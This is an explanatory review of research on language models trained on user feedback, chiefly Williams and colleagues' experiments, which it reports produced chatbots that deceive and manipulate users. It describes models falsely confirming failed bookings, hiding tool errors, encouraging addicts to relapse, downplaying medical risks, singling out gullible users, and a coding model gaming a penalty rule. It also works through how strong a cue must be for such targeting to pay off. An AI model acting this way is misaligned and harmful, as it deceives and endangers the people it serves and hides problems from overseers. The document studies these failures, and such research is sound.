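# Experimental evidence that language models optimized on user outcomes learn to steer people

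## How a reward based on users' reactions can favour steering them

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word fragment should come next. Coding tools, many shopping assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The companies that operate these products can record what people do after reading the output, such as pressing a thumbs-up button, buying something or coming back the next day, and then train the model to make those actions more frequent. In several experiments, this kind of training produced models that deceived users, encouraged harmful choices or singled out the users who were easiest to sway. Most of these experiments used simulated users, which are other language models that reply, choose or rate as a person would.

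### Training on a score

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company builds a chatbot by taking a base model already trained on text, training it further on examples of good responses, and then running reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company gives each a score, called a reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several rewards, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

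Small choices in the reward can determine that behaviour quite precisely. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit; the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward therefore shows a suggestion when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25% and shows nothing otherwise. Training leads to this rule without anyone writing it into the model, by trying out varied behaviour, strengthening what scores well and weakening what scores badly.

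Asking people to score every response during training would be slow, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a response would get. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one at Meta that estimates how likely a user is to react to a reply with a heart emoji. They call the heart a proxy for satisfaction, meaning something measurable that is used in its place. Every reward in this field is a proxy of some sort, because nobody can directly measure how much good a conversation did a person.

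### An honest reply and a flattering one

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply names the flaw, and the user, a little disappointed, rates it 6 out of 10. A flattering reply praises the plan and gets an 8. On a separate scale for what the user ends up gaining, let the honest reply be worth 5, because the user repairs the plan, and the flattering one −3, because the user loses money. (The numbers are invented.)

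If the model flatters with probability p, its average reward is 6(1 − p) + 8p, or 6 + 2p. The average benefit to the user is 5(1 − p) − 3p, or 5 − 8p. Training uses only the ratings. If the model initially flatters one time in ten, the average reward is 6.2 and the average benefit is 4.2. Once training has raised p to 0.9, the reward is 7.8 and the benefit is −2.2, but someone who monitors only the ratings sees steady improvement.

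The same arithmetic benefits the user wherever the better reply also gets the better rating, which is presumably the usual case. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But where the worse reply gets the better rating, training favours that reply, and harder optimization makes the result worse.

How often users give high ratings to replies that are bad for them is an empirical question. One well-studied case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people and validate them whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both when they judged hypothetical cases and when they chatted live. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, even though sycophancy made them less inclined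 to act prosocially and promoted dependence. The study did not train a model on these ratings, so it does not show how such training would change a model's behaviour.

The model need not intend any of this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. The incentive is a property of the training set-up, and a model may fail to act on it, for instance because it saw too little data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a clear case of a model acting on an incentive. When Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, it at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail,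 because it could not be penalised for those attempts. The company's post describes the model as having figured this out, but under reinforcement learning a habit that avoids a penalty will become more common whether or not the model has a plan.

### Annotators and users

The scores can come from paid annotators, who compare or grade responses, usually under written guidelines, or from the product's users. Han and colleagues argue for users because annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds other attractions for a company: the data are free, satisfied users suit its commercial interests, and each user's feedback could make the product more personal.

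Annotators make mistakes and can be fooled, so rewards based on their scores have the same problem. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so training can only discover tricks that work on annotators on average. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them.) Users lack this protection because their conversations contain a lot of information about them, and many products also give the model a memory of earlier ones. Carroll says in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same experiments, that any information a model has about a particular person lets it exploit that person's weaknesses.

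Suppose that a fraction g of users rate honesty 6 and flattery 8, as before, while the rest rate honesty 8 and flattery 4. If a model cannot tell the groups apart, flattering everyone changes the average rating by 2g − 4(1 − g) compared with honesty, which is an improvement only if g is more than two thirds. A model that can tell them apart can flatter only the first group and raise the average by 2g, however small that group is. With g at 5%, flattering everyone lowers the average by 3.7 points, while flattering selectively raises it by 0.1. Such a small rise would look unremarkable on a chart, and most users would never encounter the flattery that caused it.

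It is less clear whether current models use what they know about people in this way. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving models a memory profile of the user tended to increase their agreement with that user, and that contexts with more information about the user led models to mirror the user's point of view. Memory profiles did not have this effect in Llama 4 Scout, nor did user contexts in GPT 5.1. Because a profile and a long personal conversation tend to occur together, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used invented personas to vary them separately. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but reports no evidence of a broad effect. These findings concern how models respond to information about a user, not what happens when the user's reaction is also the reward.

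### When the outcome is recorded

A user outcome is anything a user does, reports or experiences after the model's output, if a company can record it and use it as a reward. Some outcomes take much longer to arrive than others.

The quickest reaction is a rating during the conversation, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. At that point the user has seen the reply but not its consequences. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback is imperfect, along with users often being unable to observe what an assistant did behind the scenes. Ratings from people who do not yet know how their decision turned out are called immediate feedback.

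A click or a purchase follows shortly after the output. Cursor's Tab model learns from a similarly quick signal, whether users accept its suggestions, and Jackson and colleagues need only 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version in front of users and collect the data for the next update. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Actions like these take more effort than tapping an emoji, so they are stronger evidence. But a purchase shows that the buyer was convinced, and it becomes clear only later whether the product was any good.

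Return visits take days to observe. Han and colleagues mention coming back the next day as a possible signal, and they measured retention as activity between the eighth and fourteenth day after a person's first day. The log doesn't show whether people returned because the chatbot helped them or because they have come to depend on it.

Results in the user's life, such as paying off a debt, passing a course or getting an illness under control, can take months. They are closest to what a reward is supposed to represent, but they are scarce, and it is hard to tell which of many replies caused them. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, including retention, can be much harder to model than emoji reactions. A partial substitute is hindsight feedback, a rating the person gives after seeing the real or simulated result.

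Scoring outputs on later outcomes can discourage flattery, since the flattered entrepreneur eventually loses the money and lowers the rating, but it can also reward gradual influence. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system, which chooses the videos or posts a person sees, cannot make anyone addicted in a single step but could shift a person over many. The incentive for such influence depends on the training method's horizon, which is how many later steps, or how much later time, it takes into account when scoring an output. A long horizon creates this incentive, while a short one removes it but still leaves the incentive to please at once.

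### What counts as steering, and what would establish it

Steering means changing what a person believes, wants or does because the change raises the model's reward. It need not be harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive.

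Manipulation is steering that gets around a person's capacity to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Deception is manipulation that leaves the person with a false belief, whether through a false statement, an omission or a misleading emphasis. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can deceive them without lying by reciting true reports of recent crashes.

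Many definitions of human deception require an intention to mislead, which is difficult to establish for a language model. *AI Deception* (2025) drops this requirement and defines deception as signals from a system that systematically produce false beliefs and so change the receiver's actions in the system's favour. The European ban on manipulative techniques also applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

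Feedback gaming means getting good feedback in ways that do not benefit the person who gives it. A gameable user is one who can be led to give good feedback by harmful means. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, as distinct from what they believe. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to keep her on a healthy diet. If the assistant is rewarded for her later satisfaction, it does better by soothing her worries about health until she is content to eat badly.

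To show that training on user outcomes produced any of these, an experiment must compare the model with the same model before that training. Pre-training text includes novels and other writing full of manipulative characters, which a model can imitate without having been rewarded for it. Instructions can also lead a model to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that a Google model could change beliefs and behaviour, but they had given the model a covert goal in its prompt, so their result shows what a model can do when instructed.

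The experiment must also show that reward rose along with the behaviour, and preferably that the behaviour appears where it increases reward. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in it selects concealment for its effect. He proposes comparing denials of trades that took place, which protect the gains, with confessions to trades that did not, which protect nothing. A preference for only the first kind of falsehood is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to the behaviour. He adds that even this would not show that the strategy originated in the model, which is a stricter question than whether training on a reward made the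 behaviour more common.

Finally, somebody has to measure harm separately from the reward. If ratings serve as both the target of training and the test of its success, the flattering model in the example passes. What the separate measure should be depends on the claim:

- For deception, researchers compare what the person now believes with the facts available to the model. If the model lacked the facts, a false statement may be an ordinary error.
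- For feedback gaming, they need a measure of benefit that stays flat or falls while the ratings climb.
- For a preference shift, they need to know how wants would have changed anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximate this with the shifts that random recommendations would produce.
- For manipulation, they can count manipulative cues in the text or measure changes in people. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict success, so a count of cues cannot stand in for an effect on people.

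The comparison for preference shifts leaves a judgement of value behind, since people disagree about which changes of mind are for the worse.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the experiments use simulated users and immediate feedback. Williams and colleagues explain that testing each new version of a model on real people and collecting their reactions would be very expensive, and may be unethical when the conversations concern matters such as drug use. Companies, however, have a commercial incentive to train on real users. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and they train Composer on real users to avoid the errors that simulation introduces. They expect the model to take on longer tasks, with less frequent feedback that is based on a complete result.

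The proposals with the largest consequences would thus train on real people and on outcomes that take days or months to appear. Few of the experiments share these conditions. A simulated user may be easier to persuade than a person, or may lack weaknesses that people have. A later outcome may show that a flattering answer was unhelpful, or it may reward influence too gradual for a short experiment to detect. How well the experimental results apply to these proposals depends on which of these effects are stronger.

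## Training on simulated thumbs-up: what the models learned and whom they targeted

Williams and colleagues took a chatbot that mostly gave sensible advice, trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and compared its behaviour before and after. They released the work in November 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. After training, the chatbot encouraged addicts to relapse and falsely claimed to have made bookings. When only one user in fifty rewarded harmful advice, it learned to give such advice to those users and to treat the others properly.

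### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. It had already gone through safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests and discourage dangerous behaviour. Each round of the experiment then ran as follows:

1. The chatbot answers a batch of opening messages. In two of the four settings, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up, and the chatbot answers again.
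2. A rating model reads each conversation together with a description of the user and scores the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 as that user would.
3. A program ranks the conversations by average score. The top sixteenth count as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth count as thumbs-down, and the rest drop out.
4. A training method called KTO makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
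5. The updated chatbot answers a fresh batch, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

Most runs used 160 openings per environment in each round, with one conversation per opening, so a sixteenth was ten conversations. Because each opening had only one conversation, the ranking compared replies to different users. A good reply to someone hard to please could therefore get a thumbs-down, which also happens with real ratings.

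Williams and colleagues calculated the score in the second step by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model assigned to each. For example, a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8 give a score of 7.4. They would have preferred to ask the model for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly, but real users leave most replies unrated, and the models the researchers tried were very bad at imitating such sparse feedback.

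Preference training usually requires two answers to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. A chatbot user normally sees only one answer and may not rate it, so the experiment used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with single rated answers.

For each answer, KTO computes r, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the current chatbot gives that answer to the probability a fixed reference copy gives it. A positive r means training has made the answer more likely. Apart from a weighting factor, a thumbs-up answer adds σ(β(r − z)) to the total that training is designed to raise, and a thumbs-down answer adds σ(β(z − r)), where z is a baseline for how far the chatbot has drifted from the reference copy overall, β is a constant (0.1 in most of these runs), and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer that training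 has already made much more or less likely has little further effect.

Williams and colleagues treat KTO as a placeholder for whatever methods companies adopt later. They argue that the root cause of the manipulation is imperfect feedback, so a stronger training method should make the manipulation more effective. Their early trials used a variant of Expert Iteration, which trains only on the best conversations. It gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

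KTO can strengthen a reply only if the chatbot happens to produce it, and at the start the chatbot produced almost no problematic replies, apart from some advice on risky actions. The authors were therefore surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. They attribute this to KTO picking up small differences between acceptable replies. For example, a reply that discourages a smoker slightly less firmly scores slightly higher, so such replies become more common, and the next round's replies vary from that new starting point.

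Memorized answers cannot explain the results either, because no run used the same opening twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 openings, 3,200 for each type of situation. To score well, the chatbot had to learn habits that worked on new users.

### Four settings

In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking, anger or theft, and often hints at wanting to give in to it. The chatbot first sees a short profile of the user, presented as notes from earlier sessions. The rating model receives an instruction about what the user wants to hear, which for a gameable user with a spending problem is that the chatbot affirms the decision to overspend.

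After training on such ratings, the chatbot stopped mentioning the consequences of harmful behaviour and began to encourage it. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin would help him through a critic's visit. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medicines from her workplace, it called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide the theft.

The booking setting involves a hidden failure. A user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. The chatbot calls a booking tool, and the tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The rating model's instructions say that the user doesn't like errors and that long, repetitive replies are bad. Honest replies scored poorly, and the trained chatbot mostly did one of three things:

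- It claimed success. It confirmed an anniversary dinner at a rooftop restaurant whose reservation system was down, for example.
- It raised doubts about the plan, so that the user might lose interest in booking.
- It carried on as if it had never called the tool, for instance by asking for more details.

These tactics are better evidence of what training can discover than the therapy result is, because nobody had asked the simulated user to reward a false confirmation or a discouraging remark about the weather in New York. The chatbot did get a hint from its instructions, which stated that users would not know about an error unless it told them, but also forbade it to give out ticket details after one.

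Simulated users who ask for advice on risky actions start out undecided. One user wonders whether online bingo is a safe way to relax, and another whether to skip a day of medication. After the chatbot replies, a language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot therefore gets more reward on average when users act, and it learned to steer them toward acting by leaving out the risks. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of the drug that protects the new organ would probably make little difference.

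In the political setting, a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right user asks a leading question, and the rating model gives higher ratings to answers that match the user's ideology. The chatbot already agreed with users a good deal before this training. Afterward it agreed with even the most extreme views, and it praised Stalin's use of force when a user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary.

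Average ratings rose in all four settings, as these figures from Williams and colleagues show:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy, all users gameable | Encouraging the problem behaviour | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking with a failing tool | Claiming success, discouraging the booking, hiding the error | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on a risky action | Leaving out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
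| Political questions | Agreeing with the user, however extreme | 6.76 | 9.62 |

To measure harm separately, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read transcripts as an outside observer and score them for harm or, in the booking setting, for lying and for talking the user out of the booking. For risky actions, they counted how often the simulated user went ahead. Problematic behaviour increased in every setting on these measures. The risky-action count is not fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini set both how likely the user was to act and how the user would rate the chatbot.

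### How far the habits spread

Williams and colleagues also tested each trained chatbot in the settings it had not trained on. The chatbot trained to advise on risky actions consistently lied about bookings, and its average rating on booking tasks was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the untrained model. The chatbot trained on gameable therapy users scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the chatbot trained on those questions.

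Habits learned in one setting did not always carry over to others. Training on bookings left ratings for risky-action advice almost unchanged (8.37 against 8.35), and training on political questions barely changed the ratings of gameable therapy users (4.54 against 4.30). One possible reason is that agreeing with a political opinion is a narrower habit than telling people what they hope to hear, but the ratings alone are not enough to confirm this.

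The researchers repeated the training with three versions of Gemma-2, Google's family of open models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Problematic behaviour rose significantly in these too. The researchers regard the Gemma results as a lower bound because they tuned the training less carefully for Gemma. In the main runs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the chatbot and, in three of the four settings, the rating model, so the chatbot might have learned to exploit quirks in how a copy of itself assigns scores. This is less likely to be the whole explanation given that the same behaviour appeared in a different model family, though all the raters were still language models.

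### How much the raters' instructions built in

In the therapy and political settings, the rating model's instructions almost describe the harmful reply, so this part of the result follows almost directly from the experiment's design.

Other parts of the result could have turned out differently. The chatbot became harmful despite its safety training, after random variation produced replies harmful enough to be worth strengthening. Without such replies, the scores would have levelled off early, with the chatbot still giving decent advice. The instructions also didn't explain how to deceive someone about a failed booking or play down the risks of a missed dose, and the chatbot reached those methods through trial and selection.

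The experiment shows feedback gaming and deception more clearly than lasting change in people. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over the older "feedback tampering" because they thought "tampering" suggested a deeper influence, such as a change in the user's preferences or values. In the therapy setting, the chatbot finds out what a user would like to hear and says it. The simulated users' wishes stay the same throughout, so the experiment could not detect a change in what users want.

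### One gameable user in fifty

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would presumably be dismayed if a chatbot told them to relapse. Williams and colleagues expect a significant fraction of real users in therapy-like conversations to prefer a difficult truth to validation, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which gameable users rewarded validation of the harmful behaviour and the others rewarded advice against it.

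Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote profiles for gameable users with traits implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and gave the other users traits implying independence. The chatbot received no label identifying gameable users, but it could read the profiles.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to tell them apart from the rest. To illustrate this, the researchers gave it two profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who wanted to control his temper after shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. The profiles differed only in character traits. When Mateo was willing to examine his anger, the chatbot told him that noticing the damage took courage and offered to look for the causes with him. When he believed the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his family and staff were to blame and that he should shout at them more.

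A short list of user traits was enough to reverse a chatbot's advice. A chatbot trained with simulated users, 10% of whom were gameable, strongly advised a user with no profile against trying methamphetamine. When the researchers added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its word as absolute truth, it recommended the drug.

The average ratings from this part of the work show how little such targeting stands out:

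| Chatbot | Mean rating from gameable users | Mean rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |

In a population with 2% gameable users, these figures give an overall average of 6.74 before training and 7.13 after training on the mixed population. (The paper does not report these averages.) A company watching the average would see a modest improvement of 0.39. Gameable users account for about 0.04 of that, and the rest comes from other users, whom the chatbot serves slightly better after training. The chatbot trained only on gameable users would average about 1.56 in the same population, a drop that any company would notice.

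Under mixed training, the chatbot learned to please the gameable minority less thoroughly. Their ratings rose only about half as far as they did when every user was gameable. The behavior also did not visibly spread to bookings, risky actions or political questions, where the chatbot's average ratings all stayed within 0.2 of their starting values.

Two features of the training may help explain how such a small group had any influence. First, gameable users started out less satisfied than other users, with an average rating of 4.30 against 6.79. In any round that ranked both groups together, honest replies to gameable users would have received a disproportionate share of the thumbs-down labels, which discourages honesty toward users who show the telltale traits. Second, the number of examples may matter more than their share of the data. If a 2% minority rates as often as everyone else, a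 product that collects a million rated conversations would receive 20,000 from that minority.

### Weaker cues

Describing a user as gullible in their profile comes close to telling the chatbot whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues also ran four variants in which the cue was arbitrary, weaker or absent. Half the users were gameable in each.

In one variant, the user profiles differed only in a favourite colour. Gameable users might own a lucky red armband, and the others a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned the association and began to give harmful replies sooner than it had when profiles described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, so that it tries fewer harmful replies at first. The variant shows that a chatbot can target users by any trait that predicts who rewards harmful advice, even one that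 is unrelated to vulnerability and that a reviewer of the company's data would consider innocent.

Another variant removed the profile, so the only cue was in the opening message. One smoker, soon to be a father, wrote that he felt ashamed and was afraid for the baby. Another, after a breakup, wondered whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible. The chatbot again learned faster than it had with the gullibility profiles.

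In a harder version, the two groups' messages were difficult to tell apart. The chatbot struggled when it had one reply per conversation but did better with two, because the user's answer to its first reply gave it more information.

In the last variant, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It readily learned harmful behaviour but often misidentified which users were gameable. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users turned harmful, as did 20% of those with other users. The published paper gives the same two figures for the variant with subtly different openings.

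These percentages probably understate the harm somewhat. The judging model tended not to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it could also see that the user was gullible. The authors estimate that without this information, a fully harmful chatbot could score at most around 90%. The 20% consists of people who wanted to hear "don't" and got encouragement instead. When the cue is poor, the harmful behavior also reaches users who gain nothing from it, even by their own ratings.

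### How strong a cue has to be

When half the users are gameable, a chatbot that cannot tell the groups apart has even odds of facing a gameable user. When only 2% are gameable, the odds are 49 to 1 against. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what kind of cue would bring the odds back to even.

Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by G if the user is gameable and lowers it by L otherwise. If the user is gameable with probability q, given the conversation so far, the harmful reply changes the expected rating by qG − (1 − q)L. This is positive only when q is greater than L/(G + L). If G equals L, the user must be more likely gameable than not for the harmful reply to raise the expected rating.

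A cue raises q according to Bayes' rule. Let g be the share of gameable users, and let the cue be k times as common among them as among other users. The odds that a user who shows the cue is gameable are then k × g/(1 − g). If g is 2%, the odds before any cue are 1 to 49, so k must exceed 49 for a user who shows the cue to be more likely than not gameable. A trait found in half of gameable users, for instance, could occur in no more than about 1% of other users. If g is 10%, k must exceed only 9, and if g is 50%, any cue that is more common among gameable users is enough.

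The ratings in the therapy experiment provide a check on the assumption that gain and loss are equal. Training only on gameable users raised their average rating by 4.31 and lowered the other users' average by 5.37. With those values, q has to exceed about 55%, and the cue has to be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among the others. The assumption therefore favors the harmful reply by setting both thresholds slightly too low, but they are roughly right.

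The profiles in the 2% experiment easily met this standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one group as dependent and the other as independent, so the two should hardly have overlapped. The result shows that a model can learn to target even a small minority if a cue identifies its members, but not that a chatbot could identify the same 2% from ordinary conversation.

In the variant with identical openings, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. If a chatbot behaved the same way towards 10,000 users of whom 200 were gameable, it would harm 150 gameable users and 1,960 others, and its average rating would drop. Training with so few gameable users would presumably make the chatbot hold back until it had stronger evidence that a user was gameable. Williams and colleagues likewise expect both percentages to depend on the share of gameable users.

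The threshold is less reassuring than it first appears because weak cues add up. If six independent cues are each twice as common among gameable users as among other users, the combination of all six is 64 times as common. Cues in real conversations overlap, so a chatbot would need more than six to reach that ratio, but a long chat history contains many.

Milder replies also raise expected reward on weaker evidence that the user is gameable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warm, noncommittal answer about smoking gains 1 point with a gameable user and loses only 0.2 with anyone else. The expected gain is then positive whenever q, the probability that the user is gameable, exceeds one sixth. At a base rate of 2%, cues with a likelihood ratio of about 10 are enough to reach that threshold. When cues are poor, training would thus tend to favour vague indulgence over open encouragement.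 Vague indulgence is also harder for anyone reading the transcripts to object to.

### What is unrealistic about the settings

Williams and colleagues acknowledge two artificial features in particular. The booking tool fails every time, and harmful actions consistently lead to a good experience and higher ratings. They say they aimed to show that manipulative behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use.

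The result probably depends much less on the failing booking tool than on the use of immediate feedback. In a real product most bookings succeed, but the chatbot sees an error message when one fails, so it can tell when a lie would earn a better rating. Rarer failures would slow the learning without removing the incentive. Immediate feedback matters more because the simulated customer rates the chatbot without ever finding out that the restaurant has no record of the reservation.

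The assumption that risky actions always turn out well is harder to defend. Some people who skip their medication feel fine that day and some feel terrible, and if the ratings reflected both, a chatbot would get lower ratings on average for encouraging people to skip it. The authors reply that a chatbot might learn to recognize the users who are likely to have a good short-term experience and encourage only those, depending on how predictable such experiences are and what it knows about the person. They tested targeting only in the therapy setting, so for risky actions this remains a conjecture.

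They generally answer doubts about realism by pointing to the 2% result. They need only a small fraction of real people to reward harmful replies in some situations, even if most users don't. It would be surprising if nobody did, and some might do it on purpose to make a chatbot misbehave. The argument is a good response to the complaint that the simulated users are unusually easy to please, but a weaker one to the concern about the cue, because the chatbot must be able to identify the small minority, and the 2% run made that easy.

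Real people may also rate less consistently than the simulated users, each of whom follows one written instruction. The paper notes that its gullible users give good feedback only when the chatbot validates what they already lean towards, so they are not gullible as raters. A real person might enjoy being told to have a cigarette on Monday and resent it on Tuesday, or might give no rating at all. Such noise would weaken the signal from any small group, so training would need more conversations to pick it up.

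As evidence from outside the simulation, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks with human evaluators. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They find the published screenshots from one of these cases, involving the company Chai Research, consistent with the behaviour of their own trained models, but say only that engagement training could have produced the chatbot's behaviour. Companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users than other chatbots do, which could explain such cases without any effect of training.

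## Safety data, filters and standard tests applied to the thumbs-up models

Williams and colleagues tried three ordinary precautions on their chatbots, which were trained on user feedback. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, deleted harmful conversations before the models learned from them, and ran standard tests on the finished models. The safety data did little to reduce harm. Filtering helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it replaced one kind of deception with another. The standard tests showed almost no change in models that were encouraging people to relapse.

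### Adding safety data

The safety data came from two public collections, HH-RLHF from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. Both contain pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Since KTO takes single rated replies, the researchers split each pair into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down example. They added these to every round of training, hoping the chatbot would then produce fewer harmful replies.

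Harm fell slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training set. PKU-SafeRLHF didn't help much more than HH-RLHF. This may be because the safety data doesn't conflict with the user feedback, though the paper does not test this. A chatbot can learn both to refuse the requests in a safety dataset and to encourage a gambler whose profile describes him as dependent on it. The chatbots in the experiment had already learned to treat two kinds of user differently, and telling a safety prompt from a therapy profile is probably easier.

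Prior safety training may offer more protection. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, risky-action and political settings so that half the users in each were gameable, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In therapy, larger models learned much less harmful behaviour towards gameable users (rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). But two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became roughly as harmful as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of that size showed little or no harm, so the protection seems to come from safety training and not from size alone.

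The training method probably matters. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several replies to one prompt (five in this case) and reinforces those that score better than the others. A harmful reply has to be among those five to be reinforced. With KTO, the thumbs-up examples came from 160 conversations, so they could include a reply that the chatbot produced once in a hundred attempts.

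This protection had limits. One 4-billion-parameter model treated both groups alike for the first half of training, then changed abruptly and ended up more harmful than two smaller models. In the risky-action and political settings, larger models became more harmful (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72). Telling the risky-action chatbot that it was a therapist removed that pattern. The results came close to those in therapy only after the researchers also described the users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the groups. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to an explicit warning sign but are also better at exploiting a subtle one, such as a message that asks for validation.

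### Filtering out harmful conversations

It should often be obvious to an outsider that a conversation deserves no thumbs-up, whatever the user thought of it. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each update and flag the harmful ones. They compared four versions of this filter:

- A short prompt asked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, and the researchers discarded the conversations that GPT-4o-mini flagged.
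- A long list of principles, covering matters such as honesty and medical advice, replaced the short prompt.
- GPT-4o-mini rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded everything above 2. In therapy, the untrained chatbot was already at about that level.
- The short prompt returned, but flagged conversations went into the training data as thumbs-down examples.

The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. Williams and colleagues also tried combining the 1-to-5 scale with the thumbs-down examples, but the combination did not have the full advantages of both.

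The most troubling result came from the booking setting. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder for users to detect, because they discover a false confirmation when they arrive at the restaurant, but a user persuaded that Bali has too many monkeys may never learn that the flight search failed. GPT-4o-mini had the information needed to detect the deception, since it could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example.

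### What the filters left in

To find out why filtering worked poorly, the researchers measured how much problematic behaviour remained in the conversations that passed the filter. They found that filtering failed differently in each pair of settings.

In therapy and politics, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot still became harmful. Among these conversations, the more indulgent replies still got better ratings. The chatbot worsened in the same small steps as the unfiltered one, until it gave replies far worse than any it had been trained on. In therapy, the share of conversations that GPT-4o-mini rejected eventually rose to almost 100%.

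A filter that only discards conversations cannot reverse such steps. Suppose it removes everything above 2 on the harm scale. Once training has moved the chatbot up to 2, some of its replies will score 3. The filter discards these, so they have no effect on the model, and nothing moves the chatbot back down. Training on thumbs-down examples should do that, but in practice it did not clearly do better.

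Williams and colleagues conclude from this that removing every harmful example may not be enough. A developer may also have to make sure that, among the harmless examples, the slightly worse ones do not consistently get better ratings. That is much harder to check, because the pattern only appears across many conversations.

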